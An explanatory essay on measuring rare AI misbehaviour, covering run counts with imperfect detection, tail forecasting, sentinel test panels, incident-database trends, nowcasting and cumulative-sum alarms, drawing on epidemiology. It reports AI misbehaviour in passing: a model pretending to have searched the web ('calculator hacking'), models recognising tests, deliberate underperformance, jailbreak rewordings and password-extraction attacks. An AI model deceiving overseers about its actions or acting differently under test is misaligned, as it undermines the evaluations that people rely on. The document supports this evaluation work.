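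Several recent frameworks list changes that should trigger a new test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically after each change to check that nothing has got worse. The triggers are a new model or provider, new prompt templates, a new method of ranking the documents the model retrieves, and a major update to those documents. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that when both the model and the prompts are changing, engineers should test the new model with the old prompts first and change the prompts only when those results are stable. Otherwise they can't tell which change caused a difference.

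*RADE* (2026) recommends running both a persistent set and a fresh one after each update, and measuring drift on the persistent set as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 2,000 requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 1.5%, and engineers know which 30 to inspect. D doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Most models answer with some randomness, so two runs of the same version will also differ, and engineers need to measure that difference as a baseline.

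When a model gains new tools, a frozen suite needs new items because none of its existing ones use those tools. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that new types of request and shifts in observed failures should also prompt a review of earlier evidence. Evaluators should retest more when the stakes are higher or less is known about the change. If a provider will neither freeze a version nor disclose what it changed, users should approve the system for a narrower range of uses.

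Some triggers for evaluation already exist in regulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to carry out a full risk-management process before they release or significantly update a model with systemic risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the Code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Deciding when a modified model counts as a new one is harder. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed basing that decision partly on how much the modification changes the model's behaviour.

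Some retests should run on a calendar, in addition to those triggered by events such as a model release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations under four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. For the median category, rates varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts and other adjustments explain an unknown part of the variation within a model's life, but whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested only at each named release would have missed it.

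### How many runs it takes

The basic calculation assumes that runs are independent and that each shows the behaviour with probability P. One run fails to show it with probability 1 − P, and n runs all fail to show it with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. The chance p of seeing it at least once is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

Moving the power to one side gives (1 − P)ⁿ = 1 − p, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − P)

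For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the number of runs needed is about 3/P.

*Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to calculate how many virus samples a laboratory should sequence. The laboratory needs 149 sequences to have a 95% chance of finding a variant that causes 2% of infections.

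This number is right only if the pool of samples mirrors the infected population, which it often does not. In one of their examples, a new variant produces more virus in each patient. Tests detect 97.5% of its infections, compared with 95% for other variants, and 80% of its positive samples are good enough to sequence, compared with 60% for other variants. An infection with the new variant is therefore about 1.37 times as likely to reach the laboratory, or (0.975 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.6). Its share of the pool rises from 2% to 2.7%, and 109 sequences are enough. If a fifth of the sequencing attempts fail, the laboratory needs 137 samples.

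New variants also spread while the laboratory is looking for them. When prevalence changes from day to day, the daily number of sequences is approximately

n = −ln(1 − p) / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_t)

where P₁ to P_t are the prevalences on each day up to the deadline. Wohl and colleagues take a variant that starts with one infection in 10,000 and initially grows by about 10% a day. Catching it within 30 days with 95% probability takes 158 sequences a day. At that point it would still cause only 0.2% of infections. Catching it before it passes 1%, which happens on day 47, takes 196 sequences a week, or 28 a day. The extra 17 days cut the daily work by more than four-fifths because most of the chances to see the variant come late, when it is common. These deadlines refer to the day somebody takes the sample, and the laboratory and reporting delays come on top.

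The growth calculation suits open-weight models, where traits can spread through copies and fine-tunes, better than hosted models. But nobody has measured the growth rate of such a trait the way researchers have for viruses.

### When a test misses most cases

For AI runs, the formula needs one more quantity, the detection probability d. A run in which the model would break in under real conditions may look harmless in a test because the simulated job gives it no reason to, because the model recognises the test, or because the scoring program overlooks what it did. The chance that a run both involves the behaviour and reveals it is P × d, so the number of runs becomes

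n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − P × d)

The table applies this to invented cases at 95% confidence.

| True prevalence | Runs needed if the test reveals every case | Runs needed if it reveals 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 748 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 7,490 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 74,890 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 7.5 million |

Wohl and colleagues need only the ratio of d between variants, because their laboratory starts from infections that clinics have already found. If clinics found only 40% of all infections, whatever the variant, a 2% variant would still make up 2% of those found, and 149 sequences would still be enough. An AI evaluator has no pool of cases already found. Every run counts towards the total, and a missed case looks like a clean run. The laboratory does have to allow for the absolute rate of failed sequencing, but it can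 see which attempts failed and repeat them.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a measured example of a low detection probability. Williams and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast its rate after release. OpenAI has begun to use this method alongside its targeted tests, according to the paper. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

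The simulation thus revealed the behaviour at about a twentieth of its real rate, a d of 5%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would have required about 8,500 real replies, compared with about 176,000 simulated ones. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they expect engineers to reduce these differences.

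More runs make up for a low d only if the misses are random. If a grader overlooks 60% of break-ins regardless of their form, 7,490 runs will probably be enough to catch one. If the grader recognises only break-ins through stolen passwords, and the model always uses a software flaw, more runs won't help. Evaluators can check the grader by giving it known cases of different kinds, but this won't show how often their items fail to evoke the behaviour.

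Graders also raise false alarms, which matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. With a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a d of 40%, the grader catches about three cases in 7,490 runs. If it also wrongly flags one harmless run in 100, it produces about 75 false alarms, and a person has to review all 78 flagged runs.

### Repeated runs of similar items

Running 3,000 different items once each can reveal a rare behaviour that running one item 3,000 times could miss, because the wording of a request can strongly affect the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful questions 25 times each without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully five times in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 times in 1,000 for the rewording most likely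 to get a harmful answer.

Survey statisticians describe the loss of information from similar observations with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per item, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different items) to 1 (always the same result). If evaluators run 100 items 30 times each, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 309 independent runs when ρ is 0.3, and to 100 when ρ is 1. The formula is only a rough guide for rare behaviours, because evaluators who have seen no cases can't estimate ρ from their data. The cautious choice is to count items rather than runs, and to count templates rather than items if one template produced many of them.

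Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise for the same sample size. Wohl and colleagues calculate that measuring the prevalence of a 10% variant to within a quarter of its true value takes 554 sequences. A laboratory can instead pool four weekly batches and give the older ones less weight (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), but it then needs 167 sequences a week, or 668 in total, to get the same precision. AI evaluators could pool weekly tests of one unchanged version in the same way. Pooling across versions is riskier because an update may change the rate abruptly.

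Repeated runs can still reveal harmful behaviour that a single run misses. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. When they took only the model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The number of samples also affected how the models ranked, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until there were about 1,000 answers per question. To estimate overall prevalence on a fixed budget, evaluators do best with many different items and few runs of each, while repetition is better for finding out how a model responds when users try a particular item repeatedly.

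### What a clean record establishes

If n independent runs show no cases, solving the formula for prevalence gives an upper limit. At 95% confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, so a thousand runs with no cases give a limit of about 0.3%. If the test reveals only 40% of cases, the limit rises to about 0.75%. A service that handles a million such jobs a day could then have up to about 7,500 cases a day.

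The same calculation applies to training. It takes at least 59 runs, all without failures, to show with 95% confidence that a recipe's failure rate is below 5%. Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that would state the number of runs, the number that failed, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate. A single fine-tuned checkpoint is a sample of one, so even if it tests safe, the upper limit on the recipe's failure rate is 95%.

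A single occurrence of an unfamiliar behaviour may not be enough to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues wanted to test whether GPT-5.4 had any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, so each could have only a 0.5% chance of being missed. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. The 3/n rule would have given one in about 233,000.

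The audit found nothing new. That result depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples, and there is little evidence for this. When Williams and colleagues applied their method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively, it found calculator hacking, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The result also covers only the conversations they sampled, which excluded file attachments, business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent.

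### Forecasting from small tests to deployment

Direct testing becomes impractical for very rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate how often rare behaviours occur from smaller samples.

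In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with a probability of 1% will usually look safe in a single test, but it is much more likely to produce the behaviour than one with a probability of one in a billion. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

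To do so, they convert each probability q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln q for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 0.001% and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. Then −ln q falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Extending the line gives 4.1 for one query in 10,000 and 2.5 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 1.6% and 8%. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably not have revealed the behaviour.

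Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the experiments tested the effect of scale but not of changes in what users ask.

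Later work found that this second condition matters a great deal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace such errors to several causes. Sampling noise tends to make the forecast too high, and a tail that bends away from the straight line can push it either way. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the small set makes the forecast too low, possibly far too low, because the line describes only the kinds of prompt used to fit it.

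They demonstrated the last problem with a model instructed to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of extrapolating from the 44 ordinary prompts could reveal how the model would respond to an attack. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. They applied this fine-tuning only to models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of risk.

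Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method, how it measures each query's probability. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the distortion. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Creating the unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

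Angell and colleagues used these measurements to predict the worst case among unseen queries accurately. But they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 questions into measured and unseen queries, so both sets probably contained versions of the same questions. This is a much easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour from a model's answers alone. They sample prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate new prompts near them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive levels of severity, the probability of reaching the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases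 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the probabilities apply only to prompts generated by their mathematical procedure, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Forecasts of more common behaviours have a better but mixed record. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, simulations by Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

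These methods reduce the number of runs needed once evaluators have a set of prompts that resembles real use, but evaluators must still sample the right conditions. For a suite that must warn of new dangers, the most serious gap is a missing kind of prompt, which evaluators can fill only by finding new kinds of items.

### When one success is enough

Much of this arithmetic may seem irrelevant to dangerous capabilities, because a capability is about whether a model can do something, not how often it does. If a danger threshold depends on whether a model can write a working attack on a hardened server, one genuine success under strong elicitation may be enough to show that the model has crossed it, even if the other 2,999 attempts fail.

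The objection is strongest when attackers can easily check results and try again. For example, an attacker can find out in seconds whether a program has broken into a server. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 2,995 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same formula evaluators use to calculate how many runs they need. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that many queries for dangerous instructions can add up to a high risk even when no single query works reliably.

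The case for counting a rare success as a capability is weaker when attempts are slow or hard to check. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover a mistake, and can't tell beforehand which of 1,000 answers is the correct one. The success rate is then part of the capability, and a threshold should include the rate that matters.

A single success may be false. A scoring program that wrongly accepts one attempt in 1,000 will produce about three false successes in 3,000 runs, and the faulty and leaked items described in the previous section can also produce them. Evaluators should therefore read the successful run and try to reproduce the result on a similar new item before acting on it, unless the danger is serious enough to require precautions in the meantime.

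Failures are much harder to interpret. Three thousand failed attempts put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the success rate with the tools and prompts used, but the rate could be higher with better ones. When testing for a capability, it therefore usually makes more sense to spend the next part of the budget on stronger elicitation with the most capable variants than on more runs of the same test.

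Strong elicitation can spoil the measurement of a propensity. Jones and colleagues note that a search for prompts that trigger a behaviour may find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and may miss cases that do occur by searching in the wrong place. To estimate how often a model breaks into a system without being asked, evaluators still need several thousand runs of ordinary maintenance jobs.

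## Sentinel tests, incident reports and rules for raising an alarm

Evaluators can't do several thousand runs for each behaviour on every variant that developers, customers and hobbyists produce. To look for early signs of trouble, they can instead run a small panel of sentinel tests on every variant. This can give warning before release, but only of behaviours that the test items bring out. Evaluators can also collect regular reports from chosen sites, such as companies that deploy a model, outside evaluators and incident databases. These reports cover real use, but they come only after release and include only what somebody notices and writes down.

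Developers already run automated tests on new versions, and public incident databases have existed for years. Combining the two into one sentinel network with a statistical alarm is not current practice; the idea is borrowed from epidemiology.

### Choosing a panel

A panel is worth running if it sends most dangerous variants and few harmless ones to full testing. Suppose ten of 1,000 variants are dangerous, and a panel flags 90% of the dangerous variants and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous variants and about 50 harmless ones, so evaluators run the full suite about 59 times instead of 1,000 and miss one dangerous variant. Only 15% of the flagged variants are dangerous, which is acceptable if a flag leads to a day of further testing, but not if it leads straight to withdrawing a product.

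Evaluators could adapt a method that epidemiologists have for choosing sentinel hospitals to the choice of test items. *Novel surveillance design exploiting network analysis for efficient, rapid detection* simulates the spread of new strains of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium, between hospitals. An algorithm first picks the hospital group with the earliest expected detection of a new strain. It then keeps adding the group that shortens the detection time most, given the groups already chosen, until it has ranked all 121 candidates. With the top 20 as sentinels, testing ten specimens a month at each site needed 33% fewer specimens than sequencing every case there, and detection was only 2% slower.

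To build a panel, evaluators could start with full-suite results from past variants. They would pick the item that best separates dangerous variants from harmless ones, then the item that catches most of the dangerous variants the first one missed. A second item that flags the same variants as the first adds little, however good it is on its own. This method selects items that detect past dangers, so evaluators should check the panel on variants they did not use to choose it and reserve some places for dangers that no variant has shown yet.

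A capability panel also needs items slightly too hard for current models, such as ten simulated servers that these models nearly always fail to break into but that a somewhat better model could.

### Choosing sites that report

The best place for a sentinel depends on the purpose of the surveillance. Holme (2018), in *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology*, simulated outbreaks on networks of human contacts and ranked people as sentinels by how soon they would reveal an outbreak, how often they would reveal one, and how long an outbreak would last before it was detected or died out. Under some conditions the three rankings differed greatly, so a sentinel that gives early warning of some outbreaks may miss many others.

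A biased sample is an advantage when speed matters most. *Benefits of Bias* (2011) explains that well-connected people tend to catch infections earlier than others. Investigators rarely have a map of everyone's contacts, so Christakis and Fowler picked students at random and monitored friends whom those students named. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the friends have more contacts on average than the students who named them.

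The nearest AI equivalents are probably companies that adopt new models within days and give agents wide access to their systems. Their heavier exposure means they would meet many problems first, but also that their reports would overstate how common those problems are. Suppose these companies run 5% of all agent jobs and see an unauthorised break-in once in 1,000 jobs, while everyone else sees one in 20,000. The overall rate is then about one in 10,000, and the companies' reports overstate it tenfold.

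*Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* accordingly scores a monitored group separately for early warning and for estimating the size of an epidemic. The early-warning score is the lag between the group reaching 1% prevalence and the whole population reaching it, and the size score is the ratio of the group's peak prevalence to the population's. An AI network that needs both could use early adopters for warning and a random sample of deployers for prevalence. It could also reweight the early adopters' reports if someone knows their share of total use.

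*A toolkit for planning and implementing acute febrile illness (AFI) surveillance* recommends considering patient volume, laboratories and transport when choosing sites. It notes that planners may prefer sites with a well-defined catchment area because it lets them calculate incidence. A deployer's equivalent of a catchment area is the number of jobs it ran. The deployer would also need logs, records of the exact version and tools used for each job, and staff who can rerun a suspicious case.

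A site's capacity limits what it can report. *Utility of sentinel surveillance as an early warning system for emerging pathogens* describes a sentinel system for fevers in Puerto Rico that cost about $700,000 a year. The system helped detect transmission early, but recruitment was capped, so it never recorded more than 53 COVID-19 cases a week during the Omicron wave. Similarly, a deployer whose staff can review 50 flagged jobs a week will confirm at most 50, whether the true number is 60 or 6,000. Reporting the number of flags alongside the confirmed cases would reveal the difference.

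A few excellent sentinel sites also leave most of the population unwatched. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, a paper on animal disease, calculates overall sensitivity by multiplying the share of the population covered, the share of time covered, and the chance of detecting a covered case. In its illustrative figures, sentinel sites detect 95% of the cases they cover, but they cover only 0.98% of the population, so their overall sensitivity is 0.93%. Farmers watching their own animals notice only 63% of cases, but they cover almost every animal almost all the time, so their overall sensitivity is 61%. For AI, this is a reason to keep an easy channel for ordinary users to report problems, even if most of their reports are poor.

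Chosen sites would need a common form. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes one for professionals who use AI in fields such as medicine and lending. It reduces each interaction to eight fields:

- what the expert asked, what the AI recommended and the reasons it gave
- how much harm a wrong answer could do
- how well the recommendation fits the institution's policy, and how well the evidence supports the reasons
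- whether the expert overrode the recommendation, and what the expert chose instead.

Because the form would cover routine use, it could show a pattern of weak recommendations before any of them made the news. But a language model fills in most of the fields and assigns the scores. If a deployer upgrades that model during long-term monitoring, the scores may shift even though the monitored system has not changed. So far, Tempest-Walters has shown only that the scoring model reproduces its own scores on a small published set of interactions. Later studies would need to test whether the scores predict harm.

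### Incident counts and exposure

Incident databases draw on the press, so they cover many more kinds of harm than a group of chosen sites could. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A rise in its monthly count can mean that AI systems cause harm in a larger share of uses, that people use them more, or that journalists have become more interested. Epidemiologists separate the first two explanations by dividing the number of cases by exposure, which here means the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

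Self-driving cars provide a rare check on incident counts based on press reports. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

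The two records differ partly because the database includes incidents outside California and the state counts collisions too minor for the news. But they can also move in opposite directions. The company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records then fell almost to zero, while incidents in the database rose with the press coverage. An alarm based on the database alone would have responded to this rise, even though the company had already taken the cars off the road.

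The database has 39 incidents for the four years with mileage data, when the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly count stayed flat while the rate per mile declined, and they suggest that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. The decline was not statistically significant, so these data are also compatible with a constant rate.

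For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows how much the product is used. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that usage data remain proprietary, and argues that AI companies should be required to support independent research, much as drug companies must monitor their medicines after approval.

Mengesha and colleagues used partial data to estimate how often US users who sought support about suicide or self-harm got a chatbot response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They combined several public figures, including user numbers, the US share of users, and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million received a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. The number of conversations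 with a bad response therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

The raw counts for the same question are almost useless. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of conversations or chatbot personas. One of these entries was based on a statement by OpenAI.

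Their better estimate also has a weakness. They had no independent count of bad responses, so they multiplied the number of conversations with all companies' chatbots by the rate of undesired responses that OpenAI had published for its own models. The estimated fall in harm per conversation therefore reflects only OpenAI's reported improvement. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the estimate is too favourable, and the error grew over time because OpenAI's share of users was shrinking.

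### Sorting trends into phases and trajectories

Health agencies usually declare whether an outbreak is growing, has peaked or has become endemic, rather than acting on a rate alone. Each label requires a different response. Two groups of researchers have proposed similar labels for AI incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues classify a problem by how exposure and harm per exposure change between two periods. A problem is Escalating if harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall, and Mitigating if exposure grows but each use becomes no more harmful. It is Concentrating if fewer people are exposed but each use remains as harmful or becomes more so. If neither trend is rising, it is Receding. If the data cannot support a direction for both trends, it is Unclassifiable. For the self-harm question, simulating errors in the estimates gave a 59% chance of Mitigating, 32% of Unclassifiable and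 10% of Escalating.

These labels describe direction, not size, so a problem labelled Mitigating can still harm more people every year. Comparing two periods also hides anything that rises and falls within one of them. Deliberate misuse is even harder to classify because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

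Abraham and colleagues define a sequence of six phases for a problem: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and rare because controls work. Their statistical rules assign each month to a phase based on how high the adjusted count is and whether it has been rising over three months.

For self-driving cars, the rules assigned the same phase to the press-based data and the state's data in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the press-based database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules assigned those months the first phase, which never applied to the state's data because collisions occurred every month. In the other 39 months, the two sources agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, which is still too seldom for a regulator to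 rely on.

The deepfake case had no official record to check against. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023. If the adjustment is right, the adjusted series signalled the rise a year earlier than the raw count. But popularity among programmers is a weak measure of how many people make deepfakes. The analysis was also done afterwards with complete data, so it doesn't show that anyone could have seen the change in March 2022.

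The label also depended on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counted as endemic with effective controls, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the problem at a structural level. Three of them also worked on the study by Mengesha and colleagues, who used the same database and declined to classify deepfake scams. The disagreement suggests that a method can give a stable answer under many statistical settings and still depend heavily on a doubtful measure of exposure.

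Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. They illustrate this with their own reading of the self-driving incidents, where they picked out Waymo's first reported crash in California, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's exit. A test with independent experts who did not know the history would be more convincing.

### Correcting for late reports

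The newest part of any incident series is too low because some reports have not arrived yet. Nowcasting estimates what the current figure will be once they have. In the simplest form, an analyst divides the number of known incidents by the share that usually becomes known within the time elapsed:

estimated incidents = known incidents / share reported so far

Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting delays for self-driving incidents. It implies that half become known within about 17 days and 59% within 30 days, while a few become known only years later. If the database has three incidents from a day 30 days ago, the estimate for that day is 3 / 0.59, or about five. But if the database has no incidents for a period, the estimate stays at zero, and more than half of the months in the self-driving series had none. Nowcasting can therefore improve estimates of a known problem, but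 it can't warn of one that nobody has reported.

Virus surveillance offers a much larger test of such corrections. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly exercise that ran from October 2024 to June 2025. Teams estimated each variant's share of infections in every state for each day from 31 days before submission to ten days after. The organisers scored the estimates 90 days later, when nearly all the sequences had arrived.

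The exercise shows why a correction is necessary. On 19 February 2025, the sequences available from outside California suggested that a new variant, 25A, had jumped from under 25% to 50% of infections in the latest week with data. The complete data later showed a gradual rise. In California, the latest week had only one sequence, from a different variant, so two common variants seemed to collapse.

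More elaborate corrections did not help much. The organisers' baseline was a fairly simple statistical model that pooled all US sequences and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, none of the teams' models clearly beat it. In California, two models built for the state beat it by 1–2%, probably because they had more local data and got them sooner. This suggests that pooling scarce data across places is hard to improve on. It does not mean that raw recent data are good enough, because the baseline was itself a nowcast. Later results on the project's dashboard show the baseline doing less well, so its advantage may not last.

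In the three states that MacArthur and colleagues examined closely, the models tended to do worse while 25A was still emerging, which is when an early-warning system most needs to be accurate, and better once it was common. The exercise also did not ask teams to predict new variants. A variant became a target only after it reached 1% of US sequences in one of the last three full weeks.

AI incident data are sparser than data on viral lineages, and the harms they describe are less clearly defined. Analysts would do well to pool reports across countries and similar products, mark the latest month as provisional, and never raise an alarm based on the last week's reports alone.

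### A running total that raises the alarm

Someone has to decide which rises in a panel's or site's readings are large enough to act on. A rule that reacts only when a single reading is far above normal misses small rises that persist. A cumulative-sum alarm, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954, can detect these by adding up the evidence across readings.

Evaluators first convert each score into a standard reading x_t by subtracting the expected score and dividing by the usual standard deviation. They then update a running total S, which starts at zero:

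S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that subtracting k pulls S down while nothing has changed, and that resetting S to zero stops a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise. The best k is half the shift evaluators want to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings whose average rises by 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onward. Just before the rise, S is 0.14. The next three readings are 1.95, 1.89 and 1.86, which take S to 1.59, 2.99 and 4.35. With h = 4, the alarm sounds on the third reading after the change. Checking each reading separately against the usual limit of three standard deviations would have missed the change, because none of the 15 crosses it.

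The following averages come from tables by SAS, a statistical software company, and assume independent, normally distributed readings. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, false alarms come about 335 readings apart, and the alarm takes 8.4 readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation. If evaluators run a second total to catch falls, false alarms come twice as often, about every 168 readings, and detection still takes 8.4 readings. Watching for falls is sensible with capability tests, because a sudden drop may mean a tool has broken or a model is deliberately underperforming.

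A running total detects a large jump slightly more slowly than a single-reading limit does. For a rise of four standard deviations, the running total takes 1.7 readings on average and the single-reading limit takes 1.2. For a rise of one standard deviation, however, the single-reading limit takes 44. New AI models can bring both large and small jumps, so evaluators have good reason to use both rules, though each adds its own false alarms.

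Counts of rare behaviours need a different k because they are far from normally distributed. Bourazas gives a version for counts:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the usual average count and λ₁ is the higher average that evaluators want to detect. If a weekly batch of maintenance jobs usually contains one break-in and evaluators want to detect a rise to three, k is 2 / ln 3, or 1.82. Weekly counts of 2, 4, 3 and 3 would then take S from zero to 0.18, 2.36, 3.54 and 4.72. Evaluators have to set h separately for these counts because the tables for normally distributed readings do not apply.

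### Twenty panels and a moving baseline

False alarms add up across panels. If an evaluator monitors 20 independent panels only for rises, one of them will give a false alarm about every 17 rounds of readings (335 / 20). If the evaluator also monitors them for falls, the interval is about eight rounds (168 / 20). With weekly readings, that means about three false alarms a year in the first case and six in the second.

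Raising h reduces the number of false alarms but delays the true ones. At h = 6, according to SAS tables, one panel monitored for rises gives a false alarm every 2,553 readings, so 20 panels give one about every 128 rounds. A rise of one standard deviation then takes 12.4 readings to detect instead of 8.4. With weekly readings, the evaluator waits four more weeks for a real signal but gets one false alarm every two and a half years instead of three a year. Daily readings would cut the extra wait to four days, but false alarms would then come about every four months.

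A surveillance system can appear to give earlier warning because it raises false alarms. *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making* compares simulated alarms based on clinic data with alarms based on hospital admissions. In a population of 2.5 million, clinics that sampled at least 10% of eligible patients raised the alarm two to six days sooner than hospital admissions in the median case. Clinics that sampled 5% seemed to do even better, but mainly because they raised many alarms before transmission had increased. Comparisons of lead time should therefore count only true alarms.

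All of these figures assume that readings are independent. Bourazas shows that if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, an alarm designed to give one false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38. AI readings could easily be correlated this way, for example because a grader that scores too generously this week will probably do so next week.

Steady progress is a larger problem. Suppose that a capability score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with each reading because models keep getting better. If the score is measured against a fixed baseline, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, S will pass the limit at the 14th reading even without noise. The evaluators would learn nothing new from this alarm, because they already knew that models were improving.

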